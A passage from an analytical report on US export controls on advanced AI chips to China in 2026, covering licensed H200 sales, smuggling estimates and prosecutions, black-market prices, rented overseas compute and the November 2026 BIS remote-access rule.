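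Other critics objected mainly to the military risk. Eight Democratic senators said the chips would help China build more lethal weapons and carry out better cyberattacks. They noted that DeepSeek had called the lack of advanced American chips its biggest challenge. The licence terms ban military use, but American officials have few ways to check how chips are used once they are in a Chinese data centre.

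Stewart Baker, a former official at the Department of Homeland Security and the National Security Agency, called Sacks's premise that the H200 would keep China dependent "a delusion", because Beijing would go on building its own industry anyway. The Washington think tank FDD (2026) argued in July that Beijing was using the imports as a stopgap until it could move fully to Chinese chips.

The events of 2026 support Baker and FDD on this point. Sacks's argument depended on Chinese companies buying H200s instead of Ascends, but Beijing did not let them do so on any scale. It allowed H200s for the one job that Chinese chips did badly and kept the rest of the market for Chinese suppliers. Huawei already had more demand than it could meet, so American sales could hardly have slowed it that year.

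Beijing's restraint also prevented the outcome critics feared most. The 879,868 licensed chips would have provided at least 880,000 H100e, about as much as Epoch AI estimates Huawei made in all of 2026. Washington had in effect licensed a doubling of that supply.

Chinese companies and their government disagreed too, though less publicly. The internet companies wanted far more H200s for training than Beijing would allow in. Officials wanted Chinese chipmakers to have customers, and there was a good case for not depending on a supplier that Washington could cut off. But in 2026 the policy hurt the labs more than it helped Huawei, and companies without a large existing stock of Nvidia chips had the most to lose.

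### Nvidia stops shipping

H200 and related sales in China brought Nvidia $2.4 billion in the three months to October. That was about 2.2 per cent of its data-centre revenue, up from under 1 per cent in the quarter before, according to Business Today. The $2.4 billion would pay for 55,000 chips at the H100's original price of $44,000, or 80,000 at an assumed $30,000. Sales had probably grown well beyond the 20,000 chips of August, although some of the money may have paid for other equipment. Even 80,000 chips would be only 9 per cent of the number BIS had approved by May.

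On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping H200s to China. Kress, the interim chief executive, told investors that the halt included orders Washington had already approved. She took over after Huang stepped down the week before in a scandal over his ties to an executive linked to Megaspeed. BIS had released its rule on foreign data centres on 16 November. Dhar reports that Nvidia gave no reason for stopping.

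In August Nvidia had held about 500,000 H200s, mainly for Chinese customers. Most of them were probably still unsold, and Chinese companies could no longer get any, even with approval from both the US and Chinese governments.

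## Smuggled chips: how many, and who used them

Under its H200 licences, Nvidia probably delivered no more than about 80,000 chips to China before it stopped in November 2026. Smugglers had already brought in several times as much computing power by the end of 2025, if the most detailed estimate is even roughly right. There is much less evidence on who used the smuggled chips, because American prosecutors have mostly charged sellers and middlemen, and few of the final buyers in China have been publicly named.

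### Epoch AI's estimate

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100e smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is three times the computing power of all the H20s that China lawfully imported before the April 2025 ban, and about a third of Epoch's total for the country. The estimate covers only chips that physically entered China, not chips that Chinese firms rented abroad.

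Every smuggled chip has to leave a lawful supply chain and then reach a buyer in China, so Epoch estimated the quantity from both ends. For the export end, it listed the cases from 2024 and 2025 that it found in indictments and press investigations, some of which drew on trade records. The chips in those cases came to nearly 300,000 H100e. Epoch then reduced the figure for allegations that may be false or overstated, and scaled it up for smuggling that nobody has discovered. Using the middle of its ranges, the calculation runs roughly like this:

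- the Super Micro case, counting between half and all of 141,000 H100e: 106,000
- the Megaspeed case, counting between none and all of 111,000: 55,000
- all other cases: 30,000
- total, less a fifth for inaccurate reports: 191,000 × 0.8 ≈ 153,000
- scaled up on the assumption that a quarter of smuggling comes to light: 153,000 ÷ 0.25 ≈ 610,000

Epoch's own simulation, which draws each uncertain number at random many times over, gives a median of 530,000 for this end.

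Epoch estimated the Chinese end by multiplying the number of grey-market sellers by the number of chips each one sells in a year, a method adapted from the Washington think tank CNAS (2025). Values near the middle of its ranges for 2024, about 75 sellers with 1,600 chips each, give 120,000 chips. Epoch assumes that about 82 per cent of smuggled chips pass through such sellers, which raises the total to about 146,000. Its final estimate for 2024, which combines both ends, is 169,000 chips.

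The combined figure for 2025 is 280,000 chips, two thirds more than the year before. Their total computing power grew faster, tripling from 159,000 to 480,000 H100e, because about half of the 2025 chips were Blackwells.

### Where the estimate is weakest

The estimate depends most on the share of smuggling that comes to light. If that share is 10 per cent instead of 25, the 153,000 H100e above imply a total of 1.5 million, and if it is 80 per cent, a total of 190,000. This range is nearly the same as Epoch's interval for the export end, 180,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch has no direct evidence for the share. It chose 25 per cent partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, and its text gives an upper limit of 80 per cent, while a footnote gives 60.

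Super Micro and Megaspeed make up almost 90 per cent of the computing power in the list of cases, and no court has yet ruled on how many chips either of them sent to China. If Megaspeed diverted nothing, the rough estimate above would fall from 610,000 to about 435,000.

The agreement between the two ends is weaker support than it looks. Five cases appear on both of Epoch's lists, and the Blackwells that journalists saw for sale in China in mid-2025 may be among those that prosecutors say Super Micro's staff diverted. Epoch's range for a seller's yearly volume runs from about 200 chips to 12,000, so the Chinese end could support almost any total of the right order of magnitude. The headline median of 660,000 also partly reflects how Epoch combined the results. Epoch gave more weight to the export end, whose median is 530,000, than to the Chinese end, whose median is 700,000, but averaging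 random draws from two such skewed distributions raises the median.

Earlier estimates are similar in size. CNAS estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, and an analyst at ChinaTalk estimated a cumulative total of 452,000 H100e. But the analyst started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch borrowed CNAS's assumptions about sellers, so the three estimates are hardly independent.

CNAS researchers found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese marketplaces, which implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s in December 2024. That would mean over two thirds of the chips CNAS thinks smugglers brought in that year were still unsold. Sellers probably exaggerated their stock, or several of them advertised the same chips. CNAS calls the data patchy and likely unreliable.

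### The gap in Malaysia's trade figures

A September 2026 analysis, summarised in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, compared trade records instead of relying on prosecutors or journalists. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Chinese importers have little reason to hide the goods from Chinese customs, since China does not forbid the sale of chips that American rules restrict.

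If the missing $3.2 billion was all AI servers, it would have bought roughly 130,000 to 180,000 H100e at the makers' prices in Epoch's list of cases, or a fifth to a quarter of the median estimate, from one country. But trade statistics often disagree for reasons other than smuggling. For example, Malaysia may record a server as an export to Singapore while China records it as an import from Malaysia. Some of the servers may also have held no restricted chips. Epoch claims only that the pattern is consistent with smuggling.

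### Two prosecutions

Super Micro Computer, a Californian company, builds servers with Nvidia chips. In March 2026 federal prosecutors in Manhattan charged its co-founder, Yih-Shyan Liaw, a sales manager in Taiwan and an outside contractor with conspiring to divert servers to China, according to the US Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*. The indictment alleges that a company in South-East Asia ordered $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025 at the defendants' direction, and that at least $510 million of them went on to China, according to AP's *3 men are charged with conspiring to smuggle US artificial intelligence* (2026).

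Epoch converts the whole order to about 141,000 H100e and the $510 million to about 29,000. It counts at least half of the order because prosecutors also wrote that most of the servers went to China.

The contractor, Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty to four counts in October 2026, and a judge will sentence him in September 2027. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and the sales manager has not appeared in court (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). Sun's plea is strong evidence that servers reached China illegally, but it doesn't establish how many did or whether Liaw is guilty. Taiwanese prosecutors indicted nine people in August over related document forgery, reportedly including a senior manager at Nvidia (Slashdot, 2026, *Nvidia Senior Manager Linked To Supermicro Scheme Smuggling AI Servers To China*).

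Super Micro is not a defendant. It said the alleged conduct broke its policies and that its current senior leaders had not known of the scheme. Nvidia called diversion "a losing proposition across the board" and said it gives no service or support for diverted systems.

A smaller case in Texas has already led to guilty pleas from Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, who admitted on 10 October 2025 to smuggling H100s and H200s. They exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of chips, and the authorities seized more than $50 million in hardware and cash, according to the US Department of Justice's *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network*. The Dallas Express' *Houston man pleads guilty in $160M Nvidia AI chip smuggling ring* reported that Hsu faced up to ten years in prison at a sentencing set for 18 February 2026. Prosecutors also charged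 two businessmen, Benlin Yuan and Fanyue Gong, in the same operation.

Epoch concludes from the plea deal that 1,776 of Hsu's chips probably reached China. At $25,000 to $44,000 each, $160 million would buy 3,600 to 6,400 chips, so probably a quarter to a half of them got through. Adding up the dollar amounts in press releases would therefore overstate what Chinese firms received. But new cases keep appearing. In early October 2026, prosecutors charged a California man with sending $300 million worth of AI servers to China.

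### Megaspeed

The evidence against Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing power, is less solid. It began as an offshoot of the Chinese gaming company 7Road and took its present name in March 2023. Its assets grew from $33 million that year to $3 billion in 2024, according to Khaleej Times' *What is Megaspeed?* (2026). Bloomberg's analysis of trade records showed that Megaspeed bought about $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware, more than any other company in South-East Asia.

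Megaspeed is suspected of smuggling mainly because it imported at least 136,000 GPUs, while Nvidia catalogued about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites, according to Bloomberg figures that Epoch AI quotes. The other 50,000 or so may have gone to China, but they could also have been in storage, in transit or at a site that Nvidia did not count, so Epoch allows for anything from none to all of them having gone there.

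The US Commerce Department opened an inquiry in 2024, and Nvidia put Megaspeed on an internal "no-sell" list in June 2025, according to The Free Press Journal's *US Blacklists Megaspeed, Six Affiliates As Jensen Huang Returns As Nvidia CEO*. The Justice Department is also running a criminal investigation. On 23 November 2026, BIS added Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List, citing a significant risk of diversion. The same day, Nvidia reinstated Jensen Huang as CEO. He had resigned over his ties to a former Megaspeed executive.

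Megaspeed says it conducts "legitimate and lawful business" and has hired outside lawyers to check its compliance. Prosecutors had announced no charges against it by early November, according to International Business Times' *Megaspeed International*. The News International's *Singapore doubles down on Megaspeed investigation* reports that Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said police there had questioned the former executive, Alice Huang, and released her because they found no basis for prosecution. Singapore is still investigating the company.

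One of the other six companies is Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba. In June 2024 Apex prepaid Megaspeed up to $474 million for a service agreement, and Megaspeed rented much of its computing power to Alibaba, according to Bloomberg's report in Hindustan Times, *US blacklists Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary over suspected AI chip smuggling links*. An unnamed source told Reuters that about $4.2 billion was paid to Megaspeed and other companies, according to The Business Times' *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal*. Both figures could be correct if the larger one covers more companies and a longer period.

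Prepayments on that scale would help explain how a company with so little money of its own could import $4.6 billion of hardware. Renting chips abroad was generally lawful at the time, so the prepayments are not evidence of smuggling, but they don't account for the missing chips either. The Chinese newspaper Global Times points out in *Alibaba rejects US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary* that BIS cited no specific violation by Apex. Alibaba called the listing "erroneous", promised to challenge it, and said that Apex had never diverted restricted chips.

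### Black-market prices

Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips cost one and a half to two times the maker's price. Prices in the individual deals it collected from press reports vary more widely. The table also includes an average from C4ADS (2026), an American research group that searched Chinese government procurement records.

| Deal | Chips | Maker's price per chip | Resale price per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
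| One broker | about 2,000 | $25,000 | $51,500 |
| Another broker | 4,800 | $37,500 | $47,900 |
| Order for an electrical appliance company | 2,400 | no figure | $50,000 |
| Grey market during the H20 ban, April to July 2025 | about 24,000, over half of them B200s | no figure | $42,000 |
| Universities and institutes, July 2025 to January 2026 | 56 | no figure | $30,000 |

At $50,000 a chip, a cluster as large as the one that trained DeepSeek's V3 would cost about $100 million, twice as much as at $25,000 a chip. The extra $50 million is as much as MiniMax spent on all its rented computing power in 2023. A start-up would have to pay the whole sum up front and could not expect a refund from Nvidia if the chips failed.

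Smuggled Blackwells were still cheap compared with lawful Chinese hardware. The 24,000 sold during the H20 ban provided about 44,000 H100e for $1 billion, or $23,000 per H100e. Huawei's Ascend 950DT recently cost about $74,000 per H100e. These prices are more than a year apart, and smuggled chips have probably become more expensive since, but their price would have to more than triple to match Huawei's. A firm with cash and a tolerance for risk therefore had a strong financial reason to prefer the black market, even after paying the mark-up.

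### The known buyers

Brokers and data-centre resellers handled most of the chips, but the public record identifies few of the customers behind them.

| Buyer | Quantity | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Universities and research institutes | at least 56 chips in about half a year | Chinese procurement records |
| An electrical appliance company | 2,400 chips | a broker's account to journalists |
| An unnamed Chinese AI company | no figure | US charging documents |
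| Alibaba | part of the $2.5 billion Super Micro order | unnamed sources; Alibaba denies it |
| DeepSeek | 2,000 to 2,300 chips | unnamed sources; DeepSeek denies it |

Universities are known to have bought only 56 chips, for $1.7 million in total. Most of the buyers have ties to the Chinese government and the defence industry, according to C4ADS. Those ties make the purchases a concern for American security officials, but a few dozen chips cannot train a large language model. C4ADS counted only chips that the documents mention explicitly and thinks the true number is much higher.

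Yuan and Gong are charged with conspiring with employees of the unnamed AI company and with a Hong Kong logistics firm, according to Mondaq's *DOJ announces shutdown of major China-linked AI tech smuggling network*.

The allegation against Alibaba matters most because of its possible size. Bloomberg's *US learnt to suspect Nvidia chips were smuggled to Alibaba via Thailand* (2026) reports that people familiar with the Super Micro case identified the South-East Asian company as OBON, of Bangkok, and Alibaba as one of several end customers. The indictment names neither company, and US authorities have not publicly accused either of wrongdoing in that case. Alibaba said it had no business relationship with Super Micro or OBON and had never used banned Nvidia chips in its data centres. Bloomberg also reports that the Chinese parent of one of Nvidia's official partners disclosed to Beijing that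 it had bought Super Micro servers containing banned chips.

Start-up labs spend too little to have bought most of the smuggled chips directly. At $23,000 per H100e, the chips in Epoch's median estimate for 2025 would have cost about $11 billion, roughly Tencent's entire capital spending that year. MiniMax and Zhipu together were spending roughly $580 million a year on computing in 2025, about 5 per cent of that $11 billion. Either much richer organisations bought most of the chips, such as internet groups, state-backed data centres and cloud companies with outside investors, or Epoch's median is too high, and both may well be true.

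### What a buyer risks

A large listed company has good reasons to avoid smuggled chips. Alibaba's shares trade in New York, its auditors see large purchases, and it sells cloud services in many countries. It could have lost its licence for 75,000 H200s, and a full Entity List designation would hurt T-Head badly. Alibaba could also legally rent Nvidia chips abroad. Buying 10,000 smuggled B200s would have put all of this at risk to gain about 23,000 H100e of computing power.

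This argument depends on the threat of punishment, which was fairly weak until November 2026. BIS had added no company to the Entity List since October 2025, and Reuters reported in June that Washington was holding back listings for DeepSeek, the memory maker CXMT and more than 100 other companies to avoid provoking Beijing. *Supermicro smuggling probes reportedly push Nvidia to tighten AI server checks further* (Chen, 2026), a trade-press article, describes Alibaba and Tencent as willing to pay almost any price for AI servers. It may be right about their demand, but it isn't evidence that they bought smuggled servers.

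A small private lab has less to lose from US penalties, because it may have no American investors or overseas cloud business, and if it is already on the Entity List, a second penalty adds little. But it would struggle to assemble thousands of matched chips, because grey-market sellers mostly deal in smaller lots. One seller told the New York Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and the listings CNAS found averaged 400 chips for separate cards and 1,200 for chips in servers. At 300 chips per order, a lab would need seven orders to match V3's cluster, and the servers might come from different makers.

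Nvidia adds to the problem by refusing to repair restricted products. Maruccia's *Federal authorities take down criminal network smuggling Nvidia GPUs to China* quotes Nvidia spokesman John Rizzo as saying that the size and complexity of data centres make smuggling "extremely difficult and risky". Nvidia has a commercial interest in this claim, and the 2025 market partly contradicts it. One reseller sold almost $400 million worth of chips in about three months, or about 9,500 chips at the average price. On Unemployment Labs' estimate, a lab with about $100 million could have bought enough Blackwells for DeepSeek's V4-Pro in a few large deals.

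### Does smuggling narrow the gap between firms?

Smuggling could help start-ups that buy no chips themselves. Data-centre operators with smuggled Blackwells need tenants, and start-ups that cannot rent from Tencent would be obvious candidates. If most smuggled chips went to such operators, smuggling narrowed the gap between the start-ups and the internet groups, particularly if the internet groups avoided the chips. It widened the gap if the internet groups were among the main buyers.

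The evidence is not enough to decide between these, but one allegation could change that. If Alibaba received half of the Super Micro order, it gained about 70,000 H100e, more than three times DeepSeek's entire stock according to Liang's leaked figure. No known purchase by a start-up comes close. The Blackwell traces in Chinese models don't settle the question, because they could come from chips rented abroad.

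Smuggling probably helped a few labs with money or rich backers keep up with the internet groups, and left smaller labs further behind. Prices and lot sizes favoured buyers with at least $100 million to spend, and other firms could benefit only by renting the chips. This judgement would change if a court found that one of the internet groups had been a major buyer of smuggled chips.

### Tracking chips in late 2026

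Most of the new measures are meant to track chips after the sale. Chen reported in July that Nvidia was tightening its checks on AI servers because of the Super Micro investigations. In November the company's board set up a committee on national security and export compliance. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had asked on television whether Nvidia knew its clients and had made a robust effort to prevent leaks.

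Since July 2025, Malaysia has required a permit to export high-performance American AI chips or move them through the country. Its trade ministry says it never gave one to Megaspeed's local subsidiary, Speedmatrix, and is checking with customs whether the company re-exported any chips, according to Știrile ProTV's *Malaezia anchetează o filială Megaspeed, client Nvidia, suspectată de deturnarea cipurilor AI*. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed a month before the permit became compulsory, and any chips that left Malaysia before July 2025 would not have needed one. Singapore complains of "limited" American help with its inquiry into AI chip deals, despite repeated requests to the FBI.

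Chris McGuire, the former US official, objects that BIS listed Megaspeed without a designation that would have extended the listing to more foreign-made goods. TSMC makes most of Nvidia's processors in Taiwan. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* counters that a separate rule already covers advanced chips wherever they are made, so the omission matters mainly for weaker ones.

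Since 19 November sellers have also needed a licence to ship high-end chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but American companies and their subsidiaries are exempt. Days later CBS News reported that some US-based companies with Chinese owners had leased or sold advanced chips to other firms in South-East Asia, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026). If such companies qualify for the exemption, officials will have to find out who owns the buyer as well as where the chips are.

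## Renting chips abroad, and the US rule of November 2026

Renting let Chinese companies use the same barred chips that smugglers were carrying into China, without breaking any rule that BIS was then enforcing. A data-centre company in Malaysia, Thailand or Japan bought the chips lawfully, and a Chinese company paid to run its programs on them remotely. ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba all came to depend on foreign capacity to some degree. Since 19 November 2026, most large rentals of this kind have needed a US licence.

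### How the rental worked

The tenant copies its training text and code to the foreign data centre, runs the job there, and copies the finished model home, while the chips stay abroad. Even a model with a trillion parameters fits on a single disk. The AI Diffusion Rule, which was never enforced, would have put export controls on the parameters of some advanced models.

Companies renting out chips and their customers relied on an old legal opinion. BIS advised in January 2009, and again in 2014, that a company providing computing capacity over a network was not subject to the export rules, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. On that view, a cloud company ships nothing to its customer. The 2023 rule on chips sent abroad "for an entity" based in China did not expressly change BIS's position.

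Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand soon ranked regularly among the ten largest importers of advanced AI chips, far higher than the size of their economies would suggest. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) says some of those chips probably went on to China, but suggests that their owners had little reason to send them there when they could sell the computing power to Chinese customers, apparently legally.

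Renting also gave Chinese firms access to better chips than they could buy under licence. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* notes that cloud access was not capped as H200 purchases were, and that it included Blackwells, with Nvidia's next generation, Rubin, to follow. Chinese firms rented from the largest American cloud companies, smaller firms that specialise in AI chips, and providers in third countries.

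### Who rented

ByteDance reportedly has a cluster with Oracle, an American cloud company. ByteDance would have reason to rent chips abroad even without export controls, because TikTok's users are outside mainland China and the company needs chips near them to choose their videos. Once it has foreign landlords, data links and engineers, it can add capacity for training language models much more easily than a company that operates only in China. By mid-August 2026, it had received only about 10,000 H200s through licensed sales.

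Tencent has said less about its foreign capacity, but in November its president mentioned both leasing and building capacity abroad when he explained why the next Hunyuan model might be late.

For Alibaba there is at least a sum of money, the prepayment of up to $474 million that its Singapore subsidiary made to Megaspeed. At $2 an hour for each chip, that would rent:

$474 million ÷ $2 ÷ 8,760 hours ≈ 27,000 chips for a year

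If Alibaba rented Blackwells instead, it would get computing power of the same order, because they cost more per hour but also do more work. The rented computing power is more than DeepSeek's whole reported stock of 20,000 H100e.

The evidence on start-up labs is mostly indirect. It includes the traces of Blackwell chips in Chinese models, which rented chips would explain as well as smuggled ones, and MiniMax's large foreign business.

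Contracts for large clusters favour the internet groups. A landlord that borrows to buy thousands of servers wants a tenant committed for several years, about as long as the servers take to pay for themselves. Alibaba puts that time at three years for its own. Renting 10,000 chips at $2 an hour for three years comes to:

10,000 × $2 × 8,760 × 3 ≈ $526 million

Alibaba could cover that commitment with one quarter's cash flow from operations. MiniMax would have had to commit nearly half of the $1.1 billion it held in September 2025 to one provider, before knowing whether its next model would sell. A start-up can rent by the month instead, but it pays more per hour and competes for whatever linked chips the long-term customers have left.

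### How much computing power they rent

Estimates of rented capacity are much less reliable than those for chips inside China. Researchers can estimate Huawei's output from its memory supply and Nvidia's legal sales from its accounts, but companies that rent out chips keep their customer lists private.

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts China's compute at about 2.5 million H100e, about an eighth of the 20 million that Epoch AI attributes to the leading chip designers worldwide. Domestic chips and remote access make up most of this, and lawful imports and smuggling add smaller but significant amounts.

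The Institute for Progress expected rented foreign capacity to reach about a quarter of China's computing power by the end of 2026, and in an October 2026 study about a third by the end of 2027. A quarter of the total means one rented chip for every three in China, and a third means one for every two. A rough conversion for 2026 is possible from figures in earlier sections:

- Epoch's total inside China at the end of 2025: about 2 million H100e
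- Huawei's estimated output in 2026: 880,000
- H200s delivered under licence: at most about 80,000
- total inside China: about 3 million, which implies about 1 million rented abroad

This leaves out other Chinese chipmakers, chips smuggled in 2026 and chips that wore out. Even so, rented capacity, much of it Blackwells, was probably about as large as Huawei's entire chip output that year. The Institute made both forecasts before the November rule, which is meant to prevent this growth.

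### The May 2026 guidance and the stalled bill

Washington first dealt with Chinese companies that bought chips for their own foreign sites. When BIS stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025, it left doubt about whether sales to such companies outside China still needed a licence. A year later, BIS issued guidance saying that they did. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* reports that it was unclear how many chips had been shipped in the meantime.

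BIS told genuine data-centre operators that they could keep using, storing and servicing the equipment they already had until further notice, according to *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). The guidance did not clearly cover renting. A Chinese company that could no longer buy Blackwells for its own data centre in Singapore could still rent them in another operator's data centre there, which made renting more attractive.

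The Remote Access Security Act would cover renting directly by giving BIS power over foreign persons' use of controlled chips through the internet or a cloud service, as Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* explains. The House passed it, but the Senate did not. BIS had supported the bill, which became awkward in November when BIS claimed much of the same power without the law.

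### What the new rule covers

BIS released *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* on 16 November, and the rule took effect three days later, with public comments open until 19 January 2027. BIS said in its announcement that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the text. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations: "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) takes the announcement as a sign that government departments disagreed about issuing the rule.

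The central provision, section 744.24, requires a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre outside the United States if the sender knows that the data centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million "aggregate TPP" (the combined TPP of all the chips in question) to Chinese companies. "Chinese" here covers any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or in one of 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including mainland China with Hong Kong, Russia and Iran. BIS will judge applications case by case instead of presuming that it should refuse them.

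National Law Review translates the threshold into hardware:

| Hardware | Number needed to exceed 12 million TPP |
|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 758 chips |
| AMD MI325X | 574 chips |
| Nvidia B200 | 334 chips |
| Nvidia B300 | 223 chips |
| Nvidia GB200 rack of 72 chips | 5 racks |

The threshold of 758 H100s is low. The AI Diffusion Rule would have let each customer receive 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, without a licence. In May 2025, BIS guidance told sellers to look closely at data centres above 10 megawatts, but 758 H100s and their supporting equipment need only about one megawatt.

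Splitting an order across buildings does not avoid the threshold if the buildings are "linked data centers", meaning sites whose physical or digital connections let them share resources, balance workloads and copy data as one system. A landlord with three linked sites in Malaysia has to count them together. Common ownership alone does not link sites, according to *BIS海外云算力限制的适用范围与边界* (2026), a guide to the rule by the Chinese law firm AnJie Broad.

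The rule also applies after the chips are delivered. If a data centre in Thailand imports chips for a Thai bank and later rents them to ByteDance above the threshold, BIS treats the change of use as a new transfer, and the operator needs a licence for it. This applies even if the operator had no part in the original import.

### Ownership checks

To show that it did not know about Chinese tenants, a seller must obtain the data centre's checks on its customers and be able to give them to BIS. The checks must cover direct and indirect ownership and control, so that a Chinese company cannot avoid the rule through a spin-off in Singapore. If the data centre refuses or cannot answer, BIS presumes that the seller knew, unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping.

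The checks extend to the tenant's own customers. Suppose a Singaporean software company rents 1,000 H100s in Malaysia and uses them to train a model for a lab in Beijing. The tenant is not Chinese, but the computing power is "for" a Chinese company, so the landlord needs a licence. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026), landlords may have to renegotiate existing contracts, which may not give them the right to ask for information about a tenant's customers.

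Buying computing power does not alone violate the rules, according to AnJie Broad, though a tenant that lies about its ownership or helps others evade the rules may be liable. The sellers and landlords carry most of the legal risk. A civil fine can reach $374,474 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, so the fine for a large server order could reach billions of dollars.

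### Video feeds, five countries and foreign foundries

BIS exempted chips that a data centre provides only for "commercial recommender systems", the software that picks which products, posts or videos to show each user. It reasoned that these systems do not pose the same threat to national security as advanced models. The system must be designed and used exclusively for ranking, filtering or suggesting, and software that generates new content does not qualify. A cluster that ranks videos during the day and trains a language model at night would lose the exemption. Anyone using the exemption must tell BIS the Chinese company's name and the total TPP it receives, and supply evidence that the company uses the chips only for this purpose.

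A separate provision requires new licences for chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, regardless of who the tenants are. BIS considers the risk of diversion in those countries higher than normal. American-owned buyers are exempt only if the seller reports each month who received which chips. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) also threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and a lower status in the US export system.

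The effect of the two provisions depends on where a company is based and where it rents out chips. A Malaysian company needs a licence for every shipment, even if it has no Chinese customers. An American company such as Oracle can import chips into Malaysia without a licence, but still needs one to serve ByteDance above the threshold. A company renting out chips in Japan, which is not one of the five countries, needs a licence only if its Chinese customers exceed the threshold.

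Data centres that already served Chinese companies on a significant scale before the rule must obtain a licence by 17 February 2027 to continue doing so. Applying by then is not enough, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. BIS did not say how much computing power is "significant", though WilmerHale thinks the threshold is probably the same 12 million TPP. Shipments already on their way had 30 days to arrive under the old rules.

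The last change affects Chinese companies that design chips and have them made abroad. BIS already presumed that an advanced logic chip from a foreign foundry was a restricted data-centre chip unless the foundry could show otherwise. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the new rule removes two of the ways to show otherwise when the designer or its parent is in China, one of the five newly controlled countries or certain other restricted countries. The designer now generally needs BIS approval or authorisation. Huawei had already lost access to foreign foundries under older rules, so the change matters more to firms that BIS had not listed by name. A start-up hoping to copy Alibaba's chip business by ordering from a foreign foundry now has even less chance of doing so.

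### One customer or all of them?

Suppose ten Chinese start-ups each rent 700 H100s in the same data centre. If the threshold applies to each customer separately, all ten are below it and the landlord needs no licence under section 744.24. If BIS adds their chips together, the total is 7,000, about nine times the limit. To avoid the licence, the landlord could offer them only 757 in total, or about 75 each.

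The rule does not settle which reading is right. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer wrote on 27 November that it "does not clearly resolve" the matter, and AnJie Broad reached the same conclusion a week later. BIS's wording gives some support to both readings, because its summary refers to data centres that supply "companies" in the plural, while the longer explanation refers to computing power for "an entity".

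Adding the customers together is the more natural reading of the main provision, because it measures what the data centre provides, not what each customer receives. WilmerHale also describes the calculation this way. Without aggregation, ten related start-ups could pool their allowances, although the ownership checks would catch some of these schemes. One point supports the per-customer reading: the filing for recommender systems must list each Chinese company's TPP separately. BIS may clarify the threshold after the comment period. Until then, a cautious data centre operator will count all its Chinese customers together.

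### What a firm can train below the line

TPP measures the speed of chips and not the work they do over time, so a tenant below the threshold can keep its chips busy for as long as it likes. With 758 H100s, which is only one more than the rule allows without a licence, at 40 per cent of peak speed for 90 days:

758 × 989 trillion operations a second × 0.4 × 7.8 million seconds ≈ 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations

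Running 758 GPUs around the clock for 90 days uses about 1.64 million GPU-hours. Training DeepSeek's V3 took 2.79 million. At $2 per GPU-hour, the 90 days would cost $3.3 million, which many small firms could pay.

The next table shows how long 757 H100s would take to train some known models if they did nothing else. The GPT-4 row uses the common outside estimate that training the model, which OpenAI released in 2023, took 2 × 10²⁵ operations.

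| Training run | Time on 757 H100s |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 (2024) | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro (2026) | 1 to 2 years |
| GPT-4 (2023) | just over 2 years |
| Meta's Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 4.6 years |

A lab willing to wait could repeat V3, which rivals the later GPT-4o, without anyone needing a licence. BIS's threshold is much better at blocking a training run that uses as much computation as GPT-4's than at blocking a model as capable as GPT-4. It would severely limit a lab trying to compete in 2026, because a copy of V4-Pro would be out of date by the time it was ready.

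Adapting a finished model is much more practical. The 38,400 gigabytes needed to train Qwen 3.8 Max would fit on 480 H100s. A company that wants its own version of Qwen for insurance claims or medical records could rent those chips abroad and stay below the threshold.

A firm could also spread inference across several providers, for example by renting 700 H100s from each of five companies whose sites are not connected to one another. The rule's application is less clear if the firm's own software divides the work among the five. Balancing workloads is part of BIS's definition of linked data centres, so a strict official could add the sites together.

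### Whom the rule hurts

The internet groups lose the most capacity because they had rented the most. Alibaba's prepayment to Megaspeed alone was enough to rent about 36 times the threshold for a year. Within days, Tencent and Alibaba told investors that the rule might delay or reduce their plans.

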